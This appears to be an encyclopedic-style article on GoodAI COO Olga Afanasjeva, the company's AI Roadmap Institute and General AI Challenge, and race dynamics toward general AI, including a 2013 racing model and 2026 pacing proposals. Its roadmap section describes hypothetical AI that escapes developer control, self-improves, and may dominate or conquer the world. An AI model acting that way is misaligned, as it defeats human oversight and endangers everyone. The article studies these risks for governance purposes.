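# Olga Afanasjeva: her work at GoodAI and on the race to general AI

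## Her career and her part in GoodAI

Olga Afanasjeva is the chief operating officer of GoodAI, a Prague company that the Slovak programmer and game developer Marek Rosa founded in 2014 to build general artificial intelligence. She also directed the company's General AI Challenge, a public contest with a $5 million prize fund. In 2017 and 2018 she helped run workshops and then a round of the contest on how to stop developers from neglecting safety as they compete to build general AI first.

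Afanasjeva's work on the AI race is of interest partly because GoodAI was itself competing in it. Rosa gave the company the mission of developing safe general AI "as fast as possible", and it then offered prize money for ideas on what to do if everyone did the same. Afanasjeva came to the problem as a manager, with degrees in the arts and in social policy.

### General AI, narrow AI and the AI race

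Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. General AI, or AGI, means a system that can learn and solve problems across many fields, including new ones, as people can. Researchers often use "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. When the events company RE•WORK introduced Afanasjeva in *General AI Challenge Launch 15 Feb 2017 Interview with GoodAI* (2017), it said that a narrow system learns one well-defined task extremely well, while a general one would learn how to learn.

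Afanasjeva used Go as an example of narrow AI in an August 2018 interview with the journalist Jan Velinger. *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (2018) appeared on Charles University's news site. Google DeepMind had built one Go program that studied human games and a later one, AlphaGo Zero, that started from nothing and taught itself. She counted both as narrow because a program that has mastered Go cannot easily apply that skill to anything else, whereas people can. She pointed out that a brain uses about as much power as a 30-watt light bulb and doesn't need millions of examples to understand something. Large language models have since made the line between narrow and general AI harder to draw, because one system can handle many kinds of task.

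An AI race is a competition to be the first to build general AI or transformative AI, which is any AI, general or specialised, powerful enough to change society drastically. The worry is that safety work takes time, so a developer who stops to do it may lose to one who doesn't. The same pressure makes agreements between developers harder to keep.

How bad this gets depends on how much of a lead the winner gains. In a winner-takes-all race, the first to succeed gains a lead that nobody else can close. Rosa gave a reason to expect something like that when he announced GoodAI. In MCV's *Keen Software CEO invests $10m in new AI firm*, he said to imagine having an AI as able as a human and telling it to make itself smarter. It would be "the last thing humans ever have to invent". If he was right, coming second brings very little benefit, and each month of extra testing looks like a big risk. If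 progress comes instead in small steps that rivals can copy, a lead matters less and developers can be more careful without losing as much.

### Education

Afanasjeva studied Czech and fine arts at the University of West Bohemia in Plzeň. She then took a second master's degree, in public and social policy, at Charles University in Prague.

When Velinger remarked that Afanasjeva hadn't come to AI from computer science, she answered that her background had been useful because AI is so interdisciplinary. She said that people who design algorithms borrow from psychology, neuroscience and economics. GoodAI was working on a system of many interacting agents with a kind of "economy" between them, which she thought was worth looking at from several scientific angles. She also mentioned AI's effects on society.

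The point about society is easy to accept, since a contest about the AI race is largely about policy. Her claim about algorithms is harder to assess because she named no design that turned out differently because somebody at GoodAI knew social science.

### How GoodAI began, and who founded it

GoodAI started in January 2014 as a research project inside Keen Software House, Rosa's game studio, which is best known for *Space Engineers*. Welcome to the Jungle's *GoodAI*, a company profile on a recruitment site, puts Rosa's investment at $10 million. He had earned the money from his games. He had wanted to create general AI since he was 15, according to AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), and he announced the project as a company in July 2015. A year later, AI Business counted 30 researchers there. GoodAI reports 20 researchers, scientists and programmers for August 2016, so the higher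 number may include other staff.

GoodAI wanted to build a system that learns as people do. Such a system has to pick up skills gradually and reuse old ones to learn new ones, so in January 2016 the company began designing a "School for AI" to teach them. It told prospective employees that it was planning ten or more years ahead and would not let narrow AI or quick commercial returns distract it, though it expected to find useful applications along the way.

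The evidence suggests that Afanasjeva did not co-found GoodAI. The company lists Rosa as "Founder and CEO" and Afanasjeva as COO. The organisers' list for a conference it hosted in 2018 gives them the same titles, and Rosa signed his account of that event, *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (2018), as GoodAI's founder. The strongest evidence that she was a co-founder is the Welcome to the Jungle profile, which says she has worked there "since its early days", but that fits an early employee at least as well as a founder. Searches in English, Czech and Russian turn up no page that calls her a co-founder.

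Afanasjeva was an early member of GoodAI's staff, though no public source gives the date she joined. She was COO by February 2017, when RE•WORK interviewed her under that title.

The AI Roadmap Institute is an initiative to collect and compare possible paths to safe general AI. GoodAI lists only Rosa as "Founder of AI Roadmap Institute", but it also credits the institute's founding to "Marek Rosa and the team behind GoodAI". Afanasjeva was part of that team, so there is some basis for calling her a co-founder, although the phrase covers everyone on the team.

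### Chief operating officer

Rosa sets GoodAI's long-term vision and leads its research and business, while Afanasjeva runs the company day to day. Her job has also included a good deal of public work. She directed the General AI Challenge from its launch in February 2017, and in March 2018 she presented its second round at OpenTalks.AI, a Russian AI conference, with the slides *Solving the AI Race* (2018).

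The largest event she organised was the Human-Level AI conference, held in Prague in August 2018. It combined three existing conferences: AGI, on general AI; BICA, on designs inspired by biology; and NeSy, on combining neural networks with symbolic logic. More than 500 people came to hear over 40 speakers.

GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* credits the creation of the combined conference to Tarek Besold, its general chair. Daria Hvizdalova of GoodAI was local chair. GoodAI hosted the conference on a non-profit basis and added a track of talks for a wider audience and two panels, one on investment and innovation policy and one on the AI race, which included finalists from the Challenge. Afanasjeva led the company's side of the event as "COO and Head of HLAI". When Rosa thanked six colleagues for their tireless work on it, he named her first.

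The programme she described to Velinger covered several approaches to AI. Irina Higgins of Google DeepMind spoke about applying findings from neuroscience to the design of AI. Ryota Kanai, who heads the Tokyo company Araya, hoped to reach general AI through artificial consciousness. Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs worked on algorithms that imitate evolution and doubted the value of setting objectives at all, because he thought solutions often turn up when nobody is aiming for them.

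The organisers also ran an online survey of attendees. Midway through the event, more than 40 percent of those who had answered expected human-level AI within five to ten years, between 2023 and 2028. Afanasjeva called them "quite optimistic". Because they had chosen to spend several days at a conference on human-level AI, the figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2018, but it gives some idea of what the people around her thought. To those who held that view, a race to general AI could reach a decisive stage within a few years.

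### The Badger report and the collective learning workshop

In December 2019 GoodAI published *BADGER*, the research design it meant to build on, with Afanasjeva listed second of nine authors, after Rosa. *BADGER* proposed making one AI agent out of many small units, called experts. All the experts share a policy, a rule that determines what each does with the information it receives, but every expert has its own memory. Training happens in two loops. In the outer loop, the researchers try agents on many different tasks and adjust the shared policy until it produces agents that adapt quickly, then freeze it. In the inner loop, an agent has to learn a new task with the frozen policy, so all the learning must come from experts sending each other messages and updating their memories. One attraction is that copying an expert adds capacity without retraining the policy. One difficulty is that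 experts with the same policy, starting memory and input will all behave identically, so the team tried giving them random starting memories, different inputs and individual labels. A second difficulty is that the learning signal has to pass back through a very long chain of steps, which makes such systems hard to train. The team reported some early success at generalising to new tasks, but called the work preliminary and said they were publishing it partly to attract recruits.

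This is the sort of system Afanasjeva had talked about sixteen months earlier, with many agents and their "economy". She is listed as an author, but it isn't clear from that how much of the design was hers.

The same idea, that learning can come from exchanges between many simple parts, led to a workshop with outside researchers. GoodAI announced it in *Open Call for Papers for 2022 ICLR Workshop on Collective Learning* (2021), and it took place on 29 April 2022 as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Afanasjeva organised it with her GoodAI colleagues Jan Feyereisl and Martin Poliak, Mark Sandler and Max Vladymyrov of Google, and Jitka Čejková of the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague.

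The title, *From Cells to Societies*, indicates the range of topics. Cells organise themselves, brains rewire themselves and societies pass on knowledge, all without a designer setting one overall objective for the parts to pursue. In most AI training, engineers choose a single measure of error and adjust the whole system to reduce it. The organisers wanted to know whether AI could learn more as cells, brains and societies do, and what it would gain besides size. They invited speakers from well outside computer science, including the biologist Michael Levin and the neuroscientist Susumu Tonegawa.

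### Her present role

GoodAI has changed course since then. From late 2022 it worked on large language models, and in February 2024 it released a public benchmark for their long-term memory, which tests how well an AI agent keeps learning from what it has encountered. It built the same kind of memory into the characters of a game, *AI People*, but closed the game to players indefinitely in April 2025. Most of its recent news is about drones that fly indoors without a pilot or GPS, which it introduced in *Prometheus* (2025). It is spinning them out into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics.

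Afanasjeva appears to have remained COO through these changes. The GoodAI team page that lists her as COO is undated, but it also lists two researchers working on Prometheus, which the company made public on 20 November 2025. The latest evidence of her position is a copy of the page from July 2026, which still lists her as COO, in charge of day-to-day activities. Whether she still held the post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

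## The AI Roadmap Institute and its maps of the AI race

GoodAI set up the AI Roadmap Institute to collect and compare research groups' plans for reaching general AI. Within six months the institute was also studying the AI race, and Afanasjeva co-wrote the account of its first workshop on the subject. It used roadmapping, which means drawing the possible paths to a future state, with the actors, decisions and risks along each path.

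### What the institute was for

New AI papers were coming out daily, and research groups often described similar problems in different words. In August 2016, when the institute was still an idea, Rosa (2016) wrote in *GoodAI One Year Later* that it would translate everyone's roadmaps into a common vocabulary that didn't depend on any one design. It would then merge them, ideally into a single picture showing where they agreed, where they differed and which steps still needed research.

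The institute dealt with two kinds of roadmap. A research roadmap describes how to get to general AI. GoodAI's listed, in order, the skills a system would have to acquire, each an open problem, and a second map showed proposed solutions. A safety or "futuristic" roadmap covers how to keep people safe on the way to general AI, and the years after it arrives. Rosa told AI Business that he hoped GoodAI's futuristic roadmap would build trust among AI developers, because he thought cooperation always beats competition.

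One can want both faster progress towards general AI and safety, but speeding up the research leaves less time for the safety work. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* gives the institute's purpose as "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". On 10 May 2017 the institute presented a session at a Berlin conference on how to reach general AI fast, and less than three weeks later it held a workshop in Prague on how to stop developers from rushing.

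GoodAI dates the institute's founding to 8 December 2016, when its team introduced it at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona. Some sources give January 2017, but the company's own list of events is better evidence.

Jan Feyereisl, a senior research scientist at GoodAI, ran the institute as executive director. Afanasjeva seems to have had no post there. GoodAI lists her on the institute's team only as the company's COO, and the account of the Prague workshop lists Feyereisl under both GoodAI and the institute but Afanasjeva under GoodAI alone. The only basis for calling her a co-founder of the institute is therefore that she belonged to the team GoodAI credits with founding it.

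GoodAI exaggerated when it called the institute independent, since six of the seven people on the institute's team list had GoodAI job titles. The institute did have outside advisers, including the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo, Julian Togelius and Roman Yampolskiy.

### The Prague workshop

Six people met at GoodAI's head office in late May 2017. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl, Marek Havrda and Martin Poliak came from GoodAI, Martin Holec from Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. All six signed the account that followed in November, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), which gives the date as 29 May. The institute's list of events gives 28 May, but that was a Sunday, so the 29th is more likely.

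They asked how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner. They largely assumed the race would be winner-takes-all, because they expected the first general AI's abilities to grow exponentially.

The group drew roadmaps in two ways. One is a timeline, a top-to-bottom series of "states of affairs" with the most important actors, actions and risk factors placed around each state. Their example covered the years before anyone has general AI. The other is a branching diagram in which each point is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. Before the workshop, GoodAI had drawn one for the period around the creation of general AI. A timeline makes it easier to see who matters and when. People drawing a branching diagram have to specify which decision leads where. As the group described them,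 neither format gives the probability of any path.

A roadmap for the next few years would look very different from one for the next century, and nobody knew which was needed. The group suggested planning for both at once, and asked what a roadmap would look like given a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, general AI has about a 1.7% chance of arriving in each of the first 15 years and a 0.2% chance in each later year. The near future therefore deserves far more attention per year, but a plan made for it has a 75% chance of being premature.

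Afanasjeva and her co-authors compared premature warnings about general AI to the boy who cried wolf. After too many false alarms, developers, safety researchers and investors may stop trusting each other and then underestimate the risk that a rogue actor deploys something unsafe. The post proposed starting with problems that matter whether general AI is near or far, such as working out why a system made a particular decision or keeping it free of bias. Two companies whose forecasts for general AI differ by a century can still both want to solve these problems.

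The proposals for cooperation follow the same approach. Developers would begin with low-stakes matters, such as training talent together, and build enough trust for harder ones. Alliances would stay open and admit newcomers gradually. Safety research would be public, and anyone could get help with it anonymously through an "AI safety helpline", without revealing what they were working on. That removes one obstacle, since a company that asks for advice on a safety problem tells its rivals something about what it is building.

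It is less clear that trust built through low-stakes cooperation would survive when the stakes are high. Two companies can share a training programme for years because neither loses much if the other cheats. In a winner-takes-all race, developers would be most tempted to cheat just when they most needed to trust each other. Afanasjeva and colleagues recognised that goodwill wouldn't be enough. They wrote that developers needed an incentive robust enough to work even on unknown actors, but left it to entrants in GoodAI's forthcoming prize contest to propose one.

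### The model behind the worry

The post's title plays on that of the first work it cites, *Racing to the Precipice*. In that 2013 paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treated the race as a mathematical game. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions, so at least one person at the Prague meeting had known the model from early on.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

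A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum *µ*, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

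Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, are both completely safe and neither knows any capabilities. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning goes up by half a percentage point. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and those wins now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has any reason to reduce its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

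When each team knows its own capability, a weak team realizes it will probably lose if it plays safe, so it takes more risks. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 takes only a quarter of the full precautions. The overall risk of disaster rises to 33%.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the stronger team can see how close its rival is and lowers its safety just enough that the rival has nothing to gain by going lower still. With these numbers, the stronger team's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

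Once teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' capability can reduce the risk. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, so that the teams are less hostile and skill counts for little, the formulas give a risk of 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams have no information.

The model assumes that there is a single contest, that capabilities are fixed, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that safety always slows a team down, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But its reasoning carries over to real races, because a leading team has a motive to take risks if it knows a rival is close behind.

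This objection doesn't apply to most of what the Prague group proposed, even though the group called transparency an essential part of solving problems like the AI race. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, and rivals learn little about that from a published safety method. The anonymous helpline fits the model particularly well because it spreads safety knowledge without revealing who is building what.

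Openness about progress is a harder case. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that very hostile teams might do better to keep what they know secret. They also pointed out that secrecy undermines the trust teams need to agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium. A developer is unlikely to sign such an agreement without a way to check that the others are keeping it. The model therefore supports openness about capabilities as part of an agreement, but gives a reason to be wary of it otherwise. The Prague post doesn't make this distinction. It cites the paper in warning that some forms of cooperation might seem intuitive but make AI development less safe, and says only that this needs further investigation.

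### Company C1 and the consortium

GoodAI published its fullest map of the race in September 2018. The accompanying text, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, has no named author, so there is no basis for crediting it to Afanasjeva. The map appears to be a version of the branching diagram from before the Prague workshop, because both follow an imaginary company called C1 and use traffic-light colours to mark good, bad and middling outcomes.

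In the first scenario, C1 builds general AI while others are still racing. C1 gets anxious, deploys the system before testing it properly and loses control of it. If the AI improves itself too fast for anyone to keep up, humans lose control of the future, and the result is either doom or an uneasy coexistence in which some people merge with the AI and others don't. If it improves more slowly, there is time to recover. The AI disrupts the economy, the groups it hurts demand action, and C1 joins a safety consortium that brings the system back under control.

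In the second scenario, companies take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They may start by working together on low-stakes issues and end up jointly developing algorithms and safety measures in a global body, which GoodAI named "United AI" after the United Nations. If they carry on in secret instead, several general AIs could emerge at once, leading to either a "war of AGIs" or a stand-off like the one after the Second World War. Secrecy could also leave C1 with a monopoly, and the outcome would then depend on C1's motives. It might conquer the world, share the wealth, keep the wealth, or lose interest in Earth and leave to explore the universe.

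In the third scenario, narrow AI gradually turns into general AI. Jobs disappear over a longer period, governments expand support for the people affected, and a consortium that regulates narrow AI gives companies a chance to build trust before the stakes rise. But companies that work only on general AI, as GoodAI intended to, might be left out of the consortium.

GoodAI concluded that collaboration between the main actors, through a safety consortium or a closer form of cooperation, is one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes. The map illustrates that view but is weak evidence for it, because its makers chose the scenarios and decided where each branch would lead. Even in the map, the consortium in the first scenario forms only after C1 has lost control, and it works only because the AI happens to improve slowly. In several other branches, the outcome depends on whether the owner is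 generous.

The larger gap is the lack of a clear reason to join. GoodAI conceded that finding the right incentives to cooperate "remains one of the biggest challenges", and the model shows why. Suppose two teams agree to be completely safe, so the stronger one will win. At *e* = 1, the rival's success is worth nothing to the weaker team, the same as a disaster, so the weaker team has no reason to sign. At *e* = 0.5, a rival's safe success is worth half as much to it as its own, and the agreement starts to look attractive, though it could do better still by signing and secretly cheating.

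A consortium therefore needs to give the losers a share of the winnings and have some way to catch cheats. GoodAI's map partly covers sharing, because its consortium would spread the benefits of general AI across society. The map includes little about catching cheats.

No public source gives a closing date for the AI Roadmap Institute, and there are few clues to when it stopped working. The Prague workshop is the last event on its list, although a later one followed in Tokyo. In November 2017 the institute was still helping to prepare the contest's round on the AI race and promising more workshops and roadmaps, but the 2018 text doesn't mention it. It probably wound down some time after November 2017, with GoodAI continuing the work under its own name.

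### The calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies in the race were making much the same argument about themselves. No known source links their proposals to GoodAI's maps, and the worry is older than the institute, as the 2013 model shows. The comparison is useful mainly because the later proposals address incentives and enforcement, which the maps lacked.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios'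 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting although all would gain from cooperating.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made the proposal closest to GoodAI's consortium. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the leading companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down, a problem missing from the 2018 roadmap. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption. The administration's suspicion is reasonable, because a safety consortium of the leading companies could also keep newcomers out. The Prague group had wanted alliances to stay open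 to new members, which would help with this.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put forward the most detailed plan from inside the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its commitments. GoodAI's consortium lacked this kind of enforcement. The evaluators could do their checks without passing one company's progress on to another, so the arrangement avoids some of the danger in the 2013 model.

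In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay also describes an incentive that doesn't depend on governments, a "race to the top" in which good safety practices attract staff and customers until rivals copy them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to lead on safety, and so pushes its rivals to race too.

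The delays Anthropic has adopted on its own so far are short, but they do set it back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to do research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, as *AI* (Parekh, 2026) noted. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the 2013 model, a small lead that everyone knows about pushes the leader to take risks, so a voluntary delay goes against the leader's incentives. The model also suggests that such delays will stay short unless the law applies them to everyone.

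In July, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, went further with *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of events in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on a slowdown that both countries can verify. In Axios' *First look*, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. In the 2013 model, that much openness is dangerous between hostile rivals who are still free to race. Kokotajlo's group wants it alongside a deal that stops the race, to help each side check that the other is keeping its word.

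## The General AI Challenge and its round on the AI race

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge on 15 February 2017, with Afanasjeva as director. The first round offered prizes for technical progress towards general AI, and the second for ways to deal with a race to build it. One problem in the second round, which the Prague workshop had left to entrants, was how to give even unknown developers a reason to put safety first.

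### A contest open to anyone

Individuals and teams anywhere in the world could enter. GoodAI planned to pay out its $5 million over several years and many rounds. Rosa (2017) wrote at the launch that he hoped to reach general AI before the money ran out.

Afanasjeva described the Challenge to RE•WORK as a "citizen science" approach to the research and an inclusive alliance of innovators, who could use any methods they liked. Some talented people lacked the computing power to take part, so Microsoft's Czech and Slovak branch gave entrants free use of its cloud. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered a graphics processor as an extra prize.

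Winners of the first round could publish their solutions under an open licence, but they didn't have to. If someone had made a breakthrough and kept it private, the contest would have given that person, and perhaps GoodAI, a lead over everyone else.

### Round one: gradual learning

*General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) explained how GoodAI would measure gradual learning, the ability to learn new skills faster by reusing old ones. Its five authors were all GoodAI researchers and did not include Afanasjeva, so the technical design was probably theirs.

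An agent, here a program that learns by acting and getting feedback, had to work through a curriculum of increasingly complex tasks while GoodAI counted its steps. Suppose one copy of an agent has learned tasks 1 and 2 and another has learned nothing. If the experienced copy solves task 3 in fewer steps, that counts as evidence of gradual learning, though Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that it isn't proof. The agent also had to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", where learning something new wipes out an old skill. After task 3, it should still be able to solve task 2 within a fixed multiple of the steps it needed before.

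The agent and its test environment exchanged bytes, and the environment also sent rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. The harder tasks came from a set by Facebook researchers and included deciding whether a string of characters fitted a simple grammar. This is easy for an educated person but extremely hard for an agent that starts with no assumptions and gets little feedback. Once an agent did well enough on one task, the environment moved it on to the next, so it gained nothing by perfecting a skill it already had.

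GoodAI offered $30,000 for agents that could finish a secret version of the curriculum within 24 hours and $20,000 for the most promising ideas. The fastest agent would take first prize. Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 entries came in, eight of which included a working agent.

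The best agent solved nearly 25% of the tasks, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, and some spent the whole 24 hours on the first task. The test's design was partly responsible. GoodAI had added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions, which made the secret tasks much harder than the public ones. GoodAI later admitted that its interface had also caused entrants unnecessary technical trouble.

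The jury found the four best ideas too close to separate and not yet convincing, so it named no winner. GoodAI split the $7,000 second prize for ideas among the four finalists: Dan Barry, a former astronaut who ran a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Ipp got the most points and the NVIDIA prize. Del Campo Novales had put in almost 150 hours in his spare time. The contest attracted capable people from outside AI research, as Afanasjeva had hoped, but they didn't produce a solution.

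GoodAI also found it harder than expected to judge technical ideas from short papers, so it decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds. The next round asked for proposals about the AI race, which GoodAI could not test by running them on a server for 24 hours and counting steps, as it could with programs.

### The Tokyo workshop

To prepare for that round, GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, at the office of the AI company Araya. The 14 participants included Afanasjeva, Rosa and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been at the Prague workshop. Shahar Avin, from Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre in Cambridge, and Stephen Cave, from the city's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also attended. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote GoodAI's account of the discussion.

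The Prague group had asked how to avoid a race. In Tokyo, people questioned that aim, since competition can focus minds and bring out the best solutions, and too much compromise can produce something nobody wanted. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership concluded that it was better to "guide, manage or mitigate the pitfalls" of the race. They promised to replace the round's working title, "AI Race Avoidance", which became "Solving the AI Race".

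Guiding a race is more realistic than preventing one. It also demands less, because a company can agree to it without slowing down. This goal suited GoodAI, which wanted to build general AI as fast as possible.

Rosa and his co-authors described three paths that AI development might take:

- On the "transformative AGI" path, a general AI changes society quickly and dramatically, and the winner probably takes all.
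- On the "Swiss Army knife" path, general AI is a collection of narrow systems. Different actors can control different parts, so power is more balanced and rivals advance together.
- On the narrow AI path, companies compete to build the most powerful specialised systems, but their progress says little about how close general AI is.

They assumed that in 2017 the race was for better narrow AI and for talented researchers, and that it was not winner-takes-all. They also assumed that at some point, "possibly 15 years" away, a widely recognised race would begin for a general AI that could improve itself, and that its winner would take all. They listed alternatives to each assumption. For example, a limit on the resources that intelligence needs might prevent anyone from gaining an overwhelming lead.

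The 2017 predictions looked fifteen years ahead, to 2032, and were too cautious about recognition. By 2026, the heads and employees of leading companies were openly calling for limits on the race and on AI that improves itself. It is less clear whether the winner will take all. Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart is consistent with rivals advancing together, at least so far.

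The post also proposed a thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Suppose everyone developing transformative AI assumes somebody else will build it first, or that they will have no part in it. They would then want rules that are good for humanity as a whole, since they couldn't count on being in charge.

But real developers know something about where they stand, and one that expects to win has little reason to pretend otherwise. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership partly answered this by arguing that even a developer that expects to win may come second. That argument is strongest early on, when nobody can tell who is ahead. In the 2013 race model, too, teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows anyone's capability. So there was a good case for seeking agreement in 2017, before the leaders became obvious.

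### Can talk of a race do harm?

A month after the workshop, two of its participants finished a paper on the dangers of talking about AI as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both a race "narrative" and a real race, including cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

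Merely talking about an AI race could do damage. If a developer believes that its rivals are racing, it has a reason to skip safety work even if they aren't. If the rivals notice and do the same, a real race begins. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites the paper, argues that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

This is a problem for a contest called "Solving the AI Race". Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership had argued for holding the discussion in public because openness builds trust, because everyone should be able to take part in a subject that affects them, and because keeping quiet achieves nothing if a race is already happening. They also wanted to avoid fearmongering, because they thought a positive approach would motivate people better in the long run.

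These are good reasons to discuss the danger, but they don't fully answer the objection, which is about how people describe it. The argument against silence applies only if there is a race, and the authors thought the winner-takes-all race was probably years away. A contest could ask how developers should cooperate on safety without telling them they are competing for everything. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh evidently didn't think GoodAI should drop the subject, since he joined its panel on the AI race the following year.

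There is no evidence that GoodAI's small contest made anyone race harder. The objection applies more strongly to governments and large companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story catches on.

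### Round two: Solving the AI Race

The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. While it was open, Afanasjeva presented it at OpenTalks.AI as the Challenge's first round that required no programming. She warned in her slides about the neglect of safety and agreements, and that the benefits of transformative AI might go to a select few. GoodAI hoped for a solution and also wanted to raise awareness and collect as many different ideas as possible.

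Entrants could submit policies, ways of analysing the race, roadmaps or better ways to approach the problem, with a summary of up to two pages. GoodAI received 59 entries from 194 registrations in 41 countries. About 30% of registrations led to an entry, compared with less than 3% in round one, presumably because writing an essay takes less work than building a learning agent.

GoodAI staff read everything and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI named five judges: Rosa; Danit Gal of Keio University, who had been at the Tokyo workshop; Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville; Virginia Dignum of TU Delft; and Rodolfo Rosini of the investment firm Zeroth.ai. They scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

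- impact, meaning how much it could improve the chances of a good future
- feasibility
- acceptance, meaning how likely the people and organisations involved were to agree to it
- integrity, meaning how ethical it was
- novelty

GoodAI's example of a test for the acceptance criterion was whether actors would publicly pledge to follow a strategy, but a developer can make that pledge and then race in secret. None of the judges worked for the biggest AI companies, so they also had to guess what those companies would accept.

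In July, *Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018) announced $15,000 in prizes for six entries. Three received $3,000 each: Kesavan Athimoolam's plan for mitigating the race, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of safety solutions, and Ehrik Aldana's theory of international coordination. The other three received $2,000 each: David Klimek's framework for managing risk, Gordon Worley's plan for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho's proposal for a guild of AI engineers.

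GoodAI's *Round results* lists Klimek twice, the first time as a top winner with what is clearly Denkenberger's biography, which would bring the prize total to $18,000. The day after the announcement came out, Worley (2018) copied its list of winners into *Solving the AI Race Finalists*. That copy has six winners and a total of $15,000.

### Two of the winning proposals

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* points out a gap in most safety research, which is that a method for making one AI safe doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. It calls such a method a "local" solution, while a "global" solution has to cover every AI on Earth. It sorts global solutions into four classes: no AI, one AI, many AIs that keep each other in check, and people who become part of AI.

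A ban on AI would need a world authority with far more power than the United Nations. The authors considered closing the world's roughly 200 chip factories, but thought enough computers probably already existed.

They considered it dangerous to let the first superintelligent AI prevent all others, though this sounds simpler. If the US used such an AI to stop a Chinese project, that would be an act of war. A rival facing that threat might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to prevent the AI's creation. This is a strong argument against trying to make the world safe by winning the race.

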